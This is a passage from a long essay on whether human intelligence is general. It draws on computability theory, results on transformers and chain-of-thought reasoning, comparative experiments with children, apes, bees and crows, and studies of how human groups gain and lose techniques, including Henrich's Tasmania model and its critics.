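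The chess example concerns skill at one task, so it doesn't measure generality, which is about breadth. Carlsen could be weak at chess by a computer's standards and still be able to learn many other things. People can also write programs that play chess better than they do, which is a point in favour of human power, if not of human brains.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They add that it would hardly matter if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They are certainly right that the fraction is tiny. A panel of 100 lights, each on or off, can show 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. If a rule answers yes or no to each pattern with no regularity, it can be stored only as a list of that many answers, far more than the very roughly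 10^14 connections in a human brain. But it is hard to see why anyone would want to learn such a rule, so the inability to learn it is a strange objection to human generality.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything they can do and can also learn useful things they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is close to what many people already mean by general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most like Chollet's from 2019, except that he calls the ability general. They think the word "general" does harm because it encourages developers to imitate humans. That may be so, but it is a reason to choose a different goal for AI, not evidence that humans are narrow.

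LeCun has since criticized language models by quoting a saying attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). But coping with the unfamiliar is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, so he seems to object more to the term than to the idea that such an ability exists.

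### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the theorem that Chollet had cited in 2017, that no method beats chance across all possible problems.

Three coin tosses can produce eight sequences. Two of them begin with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. If both are equally likely, any prediction of the third toss is right half the time. The same is true after every other beginning and for sequences of any length, so a method can do well on some sequences only by doing badly on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a truly general system is impossible, because a finite amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.

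The theorem is correct, but it gives every sequence equal weight, and most sequences have no pattern. The real world is much more orderly. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that anyone who considered all sequences equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still think tails just as likely as heads on the next toss. He also quotes Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

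One can work out what it costs to expect some order. A predictor's score is the probability it gave in advance to the exact sequence that occurred. Someone who always says 50% gives every sequence of 1,000 tosses a probability of 1/2^1000. Laplace's rule, which learns how often a coin lands heads, gives a sequence with M heads and N tails a probability of

M! × N! / (M + N + 1)!

If all 1,000 tosses are heads, this is 1/1,001, about 10^298 times better than the 50% guess. If 500 are heads and 500 are tails, it is about 25 times worse, a small loss compared with the possible gain.

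Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction highest, above the fixed guess of 73% heads, Laplace's rule and the person who spots patterns. It considers every program that could have produced the tosses so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It would eventually learn any pattern that a computer program can generate, and it would learn fastest when the program is short.

Nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor, the top rung. Turing proved in his 1936 paper that no general procedure can tell whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. A Solomonoff predictor would have to determine which programs will eventually produce another toss and which will run on without producing one, and no computer can always do that.

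One mind can be higher on the ladder than another without reaching the top. This answers the complaint by Goldfeder and colleagues that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction. But we can't tell from the ladder how high up people are, so Goldfeder and colleagues could accept all of it and still put humans near the bottom.

### What written steps add to a language model

Researchers know the design of a language model exactly, so they can prove things about it that nobody can prove about brains. Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a fixed number of layers. Each pass produces one new token, which the model adds to the sequence before the next pass. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

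A single pass through a transformer can carry out many steps in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence, however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. On the usual assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by a circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, where a gate can compute "and", "or", "not" or "more than half of my inputs are on".

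Such circuits can check brackets, because they can count the brackets up to every position at the same time. They probably can't keep track of five cups while someone repeatedly swaps them. A device with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, could do that easily, but it would take the swaps one at a time, applying each to the result of the one before. A transformer limited to one pass is short of successive steps, unlike the clerk without paper, who is short of memory.

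Writing provides those steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can solve the cup problem if it is allowed to write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much different numbers of steps add to what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the last row comes from the survey.

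| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Hardly anything more |
| About n | Whatever a device with a fixed number of states can, and some other problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that kind of time |
| No limit | Whatever a Turing machine can |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate Turing's clerk without erasing anything. For each step the clerk takes, the transformer needs to write only one step, which records what he did, including whether he moved left or right. To find out what is on the current square, it adds up the moves to get the clerk's position, looks for the last time he was there and reads what he wrote.

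These results describe idealised models, and the claim that one pass can't follow the cups rests on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time. Few experts expect the two classes to be the same. An OpenAI model settled several famous questions in this field in October 2026, but the headings in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of its results, don't include whether these two classes differ.

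A more important limitation is that the theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal settings and don't show that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the longer chains would probably take too much computing to be practical.

The steps don't have to be in words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly can do whatever chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, if neither involves chance. Its intermediate steps stay in that internal state, where nobody can read them. As with the brackets, the theory doesn't distinguish between adding paper and improving the mind itself.

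### How little universality takes

Real models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) points out that this makes a model equivalent to a device with a fixed number of states, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same input. He then gave Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, an external memory that stored values under names and served as its pen and paper. A simple program fetched the next prompt from memory, passed it to the model and stored the values that the model's answer specified. Schuurmans deliberately kept this program too weak to be universal without the model and the memory.

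Together they ran a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each rule is simple. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it leaves the 0 alone, moves right and enters state B. If it reads a 1, it also leaves the symbol alone and moves right, but stays in state A. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, so the model could receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29, and the model answered each correctly, which completed the proof without retraining the model.

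Some other models failed, and the one that succeeded couldn't reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so Schuurmans had to rewrite them all without the "otherwise". Yet with an external memory to write to, this model could in principle compute anything computable. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a language model doesn't need the external memory if its chain of thought has no length limit.

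In the 2023 experiment, a model with 540 billion parameters performed the function of a table that would fit on an index card. Some universal systems are even simpler. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, with eight rules that determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The row can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable endless pattern.

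This is a serious problem for the argument that people are general because their brains are approximate Turing machines. A chimpanzee has billions of neurons, far more than it takes to hold 15 states, and many animals can learn to respond differently to the same sign in different situations. A chimpanzee's brain could surely hold a table of 30 rules, though it might be very hard to keep the animal interested. If being a Turing machine given enough paper made people general, it would make chimpanzees general too. Paper can't explain the difference either, because endless paper would make both species universal, yet only people build aeroplanes.

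Hassabis could answer that he was talking about *learning* anything computable, not just following rules. In principle, a universal machine can do this by following the rules of a short program that tries every possible program, starting with the shortest, until it finds one that fits the data. But the search takes too long to be practical. There are 2^100 programs that are 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word stored on a computer, and testing a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years.

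The remaining task is to find the right program fast enough to be useful. People sometimes do this alone. Someone who hears the rules of noughts and crosses for the first time may see that the centre square is worth having before she has played a game. More often, people get the program from someone else. Schoolchildren learn a method of long division that other people worked out, and after that they need little more than patience and a pencil, as Turing's clerk did.

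## Experiments comparing humans with other animals

Learning long division takes the ability to follow the method and a teacher who knows it. Chimpanzees have no such teacher and may lack the ability, and psychologists have run many experiments to find out which difference matters more. Some expect people to be better than apes at reasoning in general, while others expect them to be better mainly at learning from one another.

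On both views, human power comes partly from the individual mind. The ability to copy a neighbour or follow a lesson is part of a person's cognitive capacity, as memory is. But this ability is of little use to an animal without skilled neighbours, so if it is what sets humans apart, their power depends on both their minds and their surroundings.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of human intelligence against each other. The first is that human brains, which are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains, simply make people more intelligent overall. If so, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The second, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that people evolved special skills for learning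 from others. In that case, there should be an age at which children are no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already much better at social tasks.

Researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days. The table shows the average share of correct answers in each domain and the scores on some of the tasks.

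| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

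Chimpanzees were about three times as likely as children to get the reward with the stick, which is evidence against the view that humans are born better at handling tools. However, the children were better at judging tools before anyone used them. The tie on physical tasks also depends on the stick task, which each participant had only one chance to do. Without that task, the children average about 73% and the chimpanzees 68%. The gap on social tasks remains when the demonstration task is removed, though it shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20.

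Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the children's lead on some tasks about causes. People may be better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the thoughts that make other people act. They still find it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding people and only later spread to objects.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and some were adults, so the experiment compares toddlers with much older apes. It shows that children's social advantage appears early. Human adults are clearly better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise. It also doesn't show whether children later surpass chimpanzees because of what they are taught or because their brains are still growing.

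A human ran every test, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it matters whether an ape's partner is a human or another ape. They also found the apes bolder than the children towards new people and objects, so shyness is an unlikely explanation. However, the children had spent two and a half years in human families, where adults constantly show children things, and the apes' close contact with human keepers while growing up was not equivalent to this.

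### A box with three rewards

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, so that participants could learn from their own species. The box opened in three stages. Sliding a door released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and release some apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and release grapes. The children, who were three and four years old, got stickers instead, which became larger and more attractive at each stage.

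Four groups of chimpanzees (33 animals) had the box for 30 hours each. One chimpanzee reached the third and last stage, and four others reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none the third. The children had only two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 reached the last stage. The researchers first trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to open the box completely, but this did little to help the others.

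The children treated the box as a shared task. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions when one child told another what to do, and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. No chimpanzee or capuchin volunteered food. The children also copied one another more than the animals did. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or stickers or had mostly copied what they saw. This was true of only one of the eight who never completed a stage.

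This is suggestive, but the researchers did not decide which children got help. A child who stayed near the box would hear more advice, receive more stickers and have more turns. Dean and colleagues think such explanations improbable, partly because the child who gives help is not the child who benefits. That counters the suggestion that clever children simply copy more, but keen children may still have attracted more help.

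The chimpanzees did want the better food. Some poked stalks through small holes in the box, and in all 29 cases they were reaching for the best food available. The rewards may explain part of the difference in generosity. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* quotes the researcher Horner, who wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets. Horner also thought that chimpanzees might build on one another's discoveries, but much more slowly than people do.

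Dean and colleagues note that long studies of wild chimpanzees and capuchins have found no clear case of this either. The box is a modest test of cumulative culture, in which techniques improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone, because a single child could in principle work through all three stages. The experiment measured how quickly solutions developed and spread within a group, which is only the beginning of cumulative culture.

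### Inventing a hook

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, tearing strips from pandanus leaves to fish grubs out of logs. In 2002, researchers reported that one of these crows had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Captive rooks later did the same, although rooks don't use tools in the wild.

Young children find it surprisingly hard to invent a hooked tool. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) first offered children aged four to seven a choice of tools, and the children chose a hook to retrieve a bucket. But three- to five-year-olds who had to make the hook themselves consistently failed. Even the youngest children could easily make one after a demonstration, and eight-year-olds could invent one about as well as adults. Rawlings (2022), reviewing this research, calls the early results unexpected.

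Later experiments tested which part of the task children find difficult. *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* describes a study of 110 children aged four to six, some of whom handled the materials during a warm-up. Seeing a finished hook helped only the older children who had handled the materials, and the younger ones still failed. They could probably all bend a pipe cleaner, but they had to think of doing it and realize that it would help them get the bucket.

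Children solve the problem more often when they get a stronger hint. Medical Xpress (2017) reports an experiment by Karri Neldner in which children aged three to five could choose between a pipe cleaner and a short rope. When the pipe cleaner's useful properties were easy to see, for instance that its end could bend into a hook, over 45% of the children solved the problem, compared with under 10% in earlier research. The improvement is large, but a child who has just seen the end bend into a hook has much less left to invent.

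The birds may have had a similar advantage. The University of Birmingham reports that its researchers gave children the kind of experience that crows and rooks had before their tests, including a chance to use a ready-made hook. The children then solved the problem significantly more often, and those aged four to seven did at least as well as the birds. So the original comparison doesn't show that crows are more inventive than children.

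Most of the children in these studies were from industrialised Western countries. Lew-Levy, Pope and colleagues question whether the results apply elsewhere, since children in many small-scale societies use and modify tools every day. That experience might help them invent a hook earlier. But the British children had also seen plenty of hooks, and knowing what a hook is for was not enough for them to invent one.

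Copying develops before invention, at least in this hook-making task, which fits the idea that people get most of their techniques from others. Invention still matters, because somebody has to make the first hook, and most eight-year-olds can. But the crow shows that a species can invent a good tool and still have very little power.

### Learning what nobody in the group had invented

Many researchers used to think that only humans could learn from others something too difficult to discover alone. In March 2024 two teams published experiments that challenged this, one with bumblebees and one with chimpanzees.

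*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box containing sugar solution that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside, which earned no reward, and then pushing a red one. Two colonies had closed boxes for 36 hours in total and a third for 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Training a bee to do it took about two days. The researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab because otherwise bees kept pushing the blocked red tab until they gave up.

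The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones. Five of the untrained bees learned to open the box within about 13 hours of shared practice, without any reward for the first push. All five had a partner that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees learned whose partners pushed the tabs in separate movements.

This suggests that a bee could learn the route simply by following close behind a squeezing partner, since it would make nearly the same movements and find sugar at the end. It might not need to understand the two steps or deliberately imitate anyone. Nityananda's (2024) commentary, in *Social learning and culture in bees*, has the subtitle "Simple mechanisms, complex outcomes". If a bumblebee can learn from another bee something it would probably never discover on its own, that ability alone can't be what gives humans general intelligence.

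Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees a box that took three steps to open. Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other* reports that none of the 66 chimpanzees, in two groups, worked it out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each group, and 14 others learned to open the box over the next three months. The Max Planck Society's *Learning from conspecifics* presents the result as evidence against some scientists' view that each ape reinvents complex actions instead of copying them, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the right place.

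Van Leeuwen's study also weakens the contrast that Dean and colleagues drew. Their trained chimpanzees made little difference to the others, but those groups had much less time with the box. Horner's suggestion that chimpanzees can slowly build on one another's discoveries now looks more plausible. However, Van Leeuwen told Utrecht University that this is only one study and that people are much more inclined to copy than chimpanzees, even when an action seems to serve no purpose. He suspects the main reasons for the difference between human and chimpanzee culture may lie elsewhere.

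In both experiments, people designed the box, worked out how to open it and trained the first animal. The results show that a difficult technique can spread among bees or chimpanzees once one of them has it, but not that they would ever produce such a technique themselves. Bridges and colleagues admit that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. That would hardly help the other bees, since bees in one earlier study foraged for only about eight days on average.

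In a field experiment, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees stones for cracking nuts. The chimpanzees did not use them, although a community nearby cracks nuts with tools. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* explains that captive apes in other experiments have started using tools without training, but they may have learned by watching humans. The wild chimpanzees had the right equipment, and presumably much the same brains as their neighbours, but nobody to show them how to use it.

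### Nine capacities behind human tool use

Partly because of results like those of Herrmann and colleagues, many researchers came to attribute human technology to social skills. The philosopher Krist Vaesen (2012), in *The cognitive bases of human tool use*, argued that this left out half of the story. He compared humans with other primates, mainly chimpanzees, on nine capacities:

1. Coordinating hand and eye
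2. Adjusting the brain's map of the body to include a tool
3. Reasoning about causes
4. Thinking of a tool as being *for* something
5. Controlling impulses and planning ahead
6. Learning from others
7. Teaching
8. Social intelligence, such as understanding intentions and exchanging favours
9. Language

Vaesen found striking differences between humans and other animals in every ability he compared except treating a tool as part of the body. After a macaque uses a tool for five minutes, some of its brain cells respond to objects near the tool as they previously did to objects near the hand. So a monkey's brain can also treat a tool as part of the body, and this ability can't be what makes human tool use special.

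The evidence on whether chimpanzees understand causes is more mixed. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli, chimpanzees that had learned to pull in food with a rake didn't distinguish a stiff rake from one with a floppy end. They also pulled food into a hole in the table, and all but one learned to avoid this only after 25 to 125 attempts. But other researchers found that chimpanzees could often avoid such traps on the first attempt if they didn't have to use a tool. Handling a rake may take up the attention they need to think about the hole. The chimpanzees still showed little sign of applying what they had learned about one kind of trap to another, which is the kind of generality that would matter most.

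Vaesen connects causal reasoning to cumulative culture through the time that experiments take. Trying a new way to hit a stone takes a minute, but building a boat at random can take a month, which few people can spare. As techniques become more complex, copying therefore becomes safer than experimenting, and progress stops if everyone copies. Someone who understands why a trap works can experiment with less risk because she knows what to change. To catch rabbits with a trap designed for frogs, she needs a bigger trap and different bait, but she can keep the same mechanism.

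He also argues that faithful copying is not enough to produce progress. Early humans made a teardrop-shaped stone tool, the Acheulean hand axe, from Africa to Wales for about a million years. They must have passed the technique on accurately, yet later generations did not clearly build on it. This is a good reason to doubt that copying alone is enough, but a lack of causal reasoning is only one possible explanation for the standstill. Vaesen says nobody knows whether better causal reasoning ended it.

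Critics pointed out that some of Vaesen's nine capacities might be results of human culture rather than causes of it. A child who grows up among machines and explanations gets a lot of practice thinking about causes. Vaesen agreed this was possible but said there was too little evidence from different cultures to decide. He also softened his claim about the fourth capacity after commentators pointed to signs that chimpanzees, too, may come to see a tool as being for one purpose.

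In his reply, *From individual cognition to populational culture*, he conceded that individual abilities do not fully explain cumulative culture. A full explanation must also include how people organise themselves and how techniques spread through populations. The later debate over technical reasoning and chains of learners takes up that question. But he added that larger populations develop specialised work and institutions only if their members have the right abilities. Otherwise, many other species with large populations would have done so too.

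### General intelligence across species

In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species and found that those scoring highly on social measures also tended to score highly on technical measures and on measures related to finding food. This was the strongest evidence Vaesen found for general intelligence in animals, and Vaesen considered it a particularly compelling sign that these abilities evolved together.

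This pattern resembles g, but it appears across species instead of individuals. Its cause is just as uncertain, since evolution may have happened to improve several separate abilities at the same time. The pattern may still be compatible with the findings of Herrmann and colleagues, because abilities could rise together across 62 species while one of them, social learning, rose unusually far in humans.

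The economist Robin Hanson suggests instead, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a brain is general because it has a very large set of mental tools that it can combine in many ways. He thinks our ancestors at some point had enough of these tools to copy one another reliably. In his account, this changed the growth rate of human abilities without immediately making anyone much more able, and culture produced the later gains.

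Hanson's idea explains how toddlers and chimpanzees could do about equally well with objects while their species differ so much in power. A small advantage in copying could have enormous effects if it lets techniques accumulate. But the idea is speculation, and the bumblebees make it hard to say what "reliably" has to mean. People also copy many kinds of action from many people and pass on what they learn with improvements, and the experiments with boxes test only a small part of that.

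### Apes raised among people

Gloor doubted that human society could do much for chimpanzee children. Raising an ape like a human child comes closest to testing this. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a baby chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their infant son for nine months. She was ahead of him at some physical tasks at first, but she never learned to talk.

Speech is an unfair test for apes because they have so little control over their voices, so later researchers taught them signs or symbols instead. The most famous of these apes, the bonobo Kanzi, learned to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. Researchers also showed him how to knock sharp flakes off a stone, but he never made them as well as human ancestors did more than two million years ago. Vaesen thinks his poorer flakes prove very little, because the rewards in the experiments were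 peculiar and a bonobo's body may not be suited to the work.

Growing up with people may nevertheless have helped Kanzi learn to make stone tools. In earlier studies of stone flaking, apes raised among humans were given full demonstrations from the start. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that chimpanzees without that upbringing did not learn to make or use sharp stone tools. Comparing them with Kanzi can't establish how much his upbringing helped, because he was one unusual animal of another species and was taught differently.

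These cases give Gloor limited support. An ape in human surroundings can learn to do things it would probably never do in the wild, but no ape has gained more than a small part of human ability this way. A child in the same household learns far more, which is strong evidence against the idea that general intelligence lies entirely in tools and surroundings.

These experiments provide less evidence about which difference between an ape and a child is responsible. A human home is full of objects made for human hands, and parents teach in ways that have worked with children, so Baumann's point about lions applies to chimpanzees too.

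## Evidence from populations that gain and lose techniques

Two groups of people have much the same brains, unlike a chimpanzee and a child. If one group hunts seals through the ice while the other starves on the same shore, the difference must come mostly from what they have learned and what equipment they have.

### Why people can live almost anywhere

By 5,000 years ago people had spread to nearly every habitat on land except Antarctica, with only a small contribution from local genetic changes. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) attribute this spread to people's unusual ability to learn from one another. They accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but think nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of these habitats. They argue that people survive through cumulative culture, and that many don't understand the techniques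 they use.

The main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada. To get through a winter, a family needed coats made from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed their boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread, and used a double stitch to keep water out. They had no trees, so they heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat through a moss wick. To get the fat, someone had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and stand over it with a harpoon, sometimes for hours in the dark.

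In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) gives individual reasoning a larger role. Animals and plants take many generations to evolve a new defence, but a person can think of a new trap, or a way to remove a poison, and test it within a lifetime. People can do this in any habitat because they have intuitive ideas about how objects, living things and other minds work.

He cites an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance and filled it with smoke from a burning termite nest. Smoke came out of the other entrances, so they sealed those and dug where they heard the animal move. After they had dug several holes without finding it, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first try.

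The vine looks improvised, while the use of termite nests was probably old knowledge. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of their reasoning and improvised the rest. He also thinks that parkas and harpoons help the Inuit live in the Arctic much more than any change in their bodies does. So both theories include reasoning and inheritance, and they differ most clearly over whether people understand the techniques they use. If techniques come from reasoning about causes, the people who use them should generally know why they work, but Boyd and colleagues expect that often nobody does.

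Fijian women who are pregnant or breastfeeding avoid certain fish that can contain dangerous toxins. They agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but cyanide in amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who relied on taste and shortened the process would be worse off than one who did what her mother did.

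People use techniques they don't understand, but this doesn't show how the techniques arose. Someone may once have worked out why a technique works, and later generations may have forgotten the reason. Understanding also helps people adapt a technique when conditions change, as *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues.

Boyd and colleagues also explain why copying alone can't account for human success. If copying only saves people the trouble of finding things out, the first copiers do well because they get good techniques without that effort. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and in a changing environment more of what they learn is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better adapted than if nobody had copied.

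A population benefits only if copying also leads to better techniques. This can happen when people rely on their own judgement if the evidence is clear and copy if it isn't, or when they start from someone's good bow and make small changes to it. People can also copy whoever is most successful, which takes very little thought. A hunter who copies every detail of his uncle's better bow will get the detail that matters, even if he doesn't know which one it is.

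### Explorers who starved where others lived

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts. Yet Inuit had lived in the region for at least 700 years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there, starting in 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he completed the passage.

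Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* tells a similar story about Robert Burke, who set out across Australia in 1860 with three companions and twelve weeks of food. Supplies ran short on the way back. Burke and two of the others died, and the fourth survived because Aboriginal people took him in.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough, and they are surely right. But their evidence here is anecdotal rather than experimental. The Netsilik lived in small groups, and their methods might not have fed 129 men who arrived together. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's crew. Disastrous expeditions are more likely to become famous than uneventful ones, so a collection of famous expeditions probably exaggerates how badly newcomers do. And a few seasons of hunger reveal little about what the same people might have invented in ten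 generations.

Amundsen's success also depended on his mind. In two winters he learned much of what the Netsilik knew, far more than any ape has learned from living with people.

### Forty years without kayaks

In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit, a small, isolated group in north-west Greenland. It apparently killed many of the older people, who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who visited in 1853 and 1861 found the group without kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. According to Boyd and colleagues, they remembered these tools but could not recreate them.

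Around 1862, some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

The loss of the kayak is better evidence than Franklin's expedition because it concerns one people in one place, whose brains can't have changed much in forty years. They had strong reason to reinvent the kayak and knew that it was possible. But the epidemic killed particular experts as well as shrinking the group, so the case doesn't show that a group forgets techniques merely because it is small.

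### Tasmania and the arithmetic of copying

Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that a group can lose skills just by being too small. His example was Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

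The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians once had more techniques. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared about 3,800 years ago, although early European visitors found the fishing excellent.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. The outcome depends on the number of learners (N), the amount by which a typical learner falls short of the expert (α), and how widely the learners' results vary (β). The average skill changes for three reasons:

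1. The best of N people is better than the average person by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has a better expert to copy, but doubling the group adds only 0.69β.
2. Copying is imperfect, and the most common result is α below the expert.
3. A few learners do unusually well through luck or experiment. Henrich assumes a lopsided spread of results called a Gumbel distribution, in which these successes raise the average by 0.577β.

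In each generation, the average skill therefore changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If α is 9 and β is 1, a group of 10,000 learners improves by about 0.8 per generation, while a group of 1,000 gets worse by about 1.5. A group neither improves nor gets worse when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 4,550 in this case. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher ratio of α to β, so they need more learners.

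| α/β | Learners needed to maintain the skill |
|---|---|
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 12,400 |

These numbers refer only to people who might learn a particular skill. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners. A group of that size would keep a skill with a ratio of 7 and lose one with a ratio of 8. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished.

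But nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools. Henrich hoped archaeologists would do so by experiment. Without those measurements, the model can show that isolation could destroy difficult skills and leave easy ones intact, but not that 1,000 learners were too few to maintain any particular tool.

Some archaeologists thought the Tasmanians had sensibly given up things they didn't need in their climate. Henrich replied by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh and people also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians used bows, nets, bird snares and barbed spears, and their population was at least twice as large. The comparison makes climate a less likely explanation, but the two places could differ in many other ways.

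### What the Tasmanians actually lost

Krist Vaesen, the philosopher who listed nine capacities behind human tool use, became one of the model's main critics. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard et al., 2016), he and three archaeologists argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Yet the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and they passed on a rich repertoire of songs and dances. If a shortage of learners caused people to lose the most difficult skills first, bone points should have outlasted all of these.

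A serious objection to the Tasmanian example is that the Tasmanians may never have fished. One archaeologist suggested that the fish bones taken as evidence of fishing came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answered that if the Tasmanians never fished, their failure to start was just as puzzling. But his model is about how groups lose skills, so it doesn't apply if the Tasmanians never had fishhooks.

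Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In Vaesen's simulations, group size makes no difference to skill if people only copy the majority, or if children learn only from their parents. A group that loses its best craftsmen can also practise more. If its members catch 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100, they may well keep using them rather than switch to something simpler.

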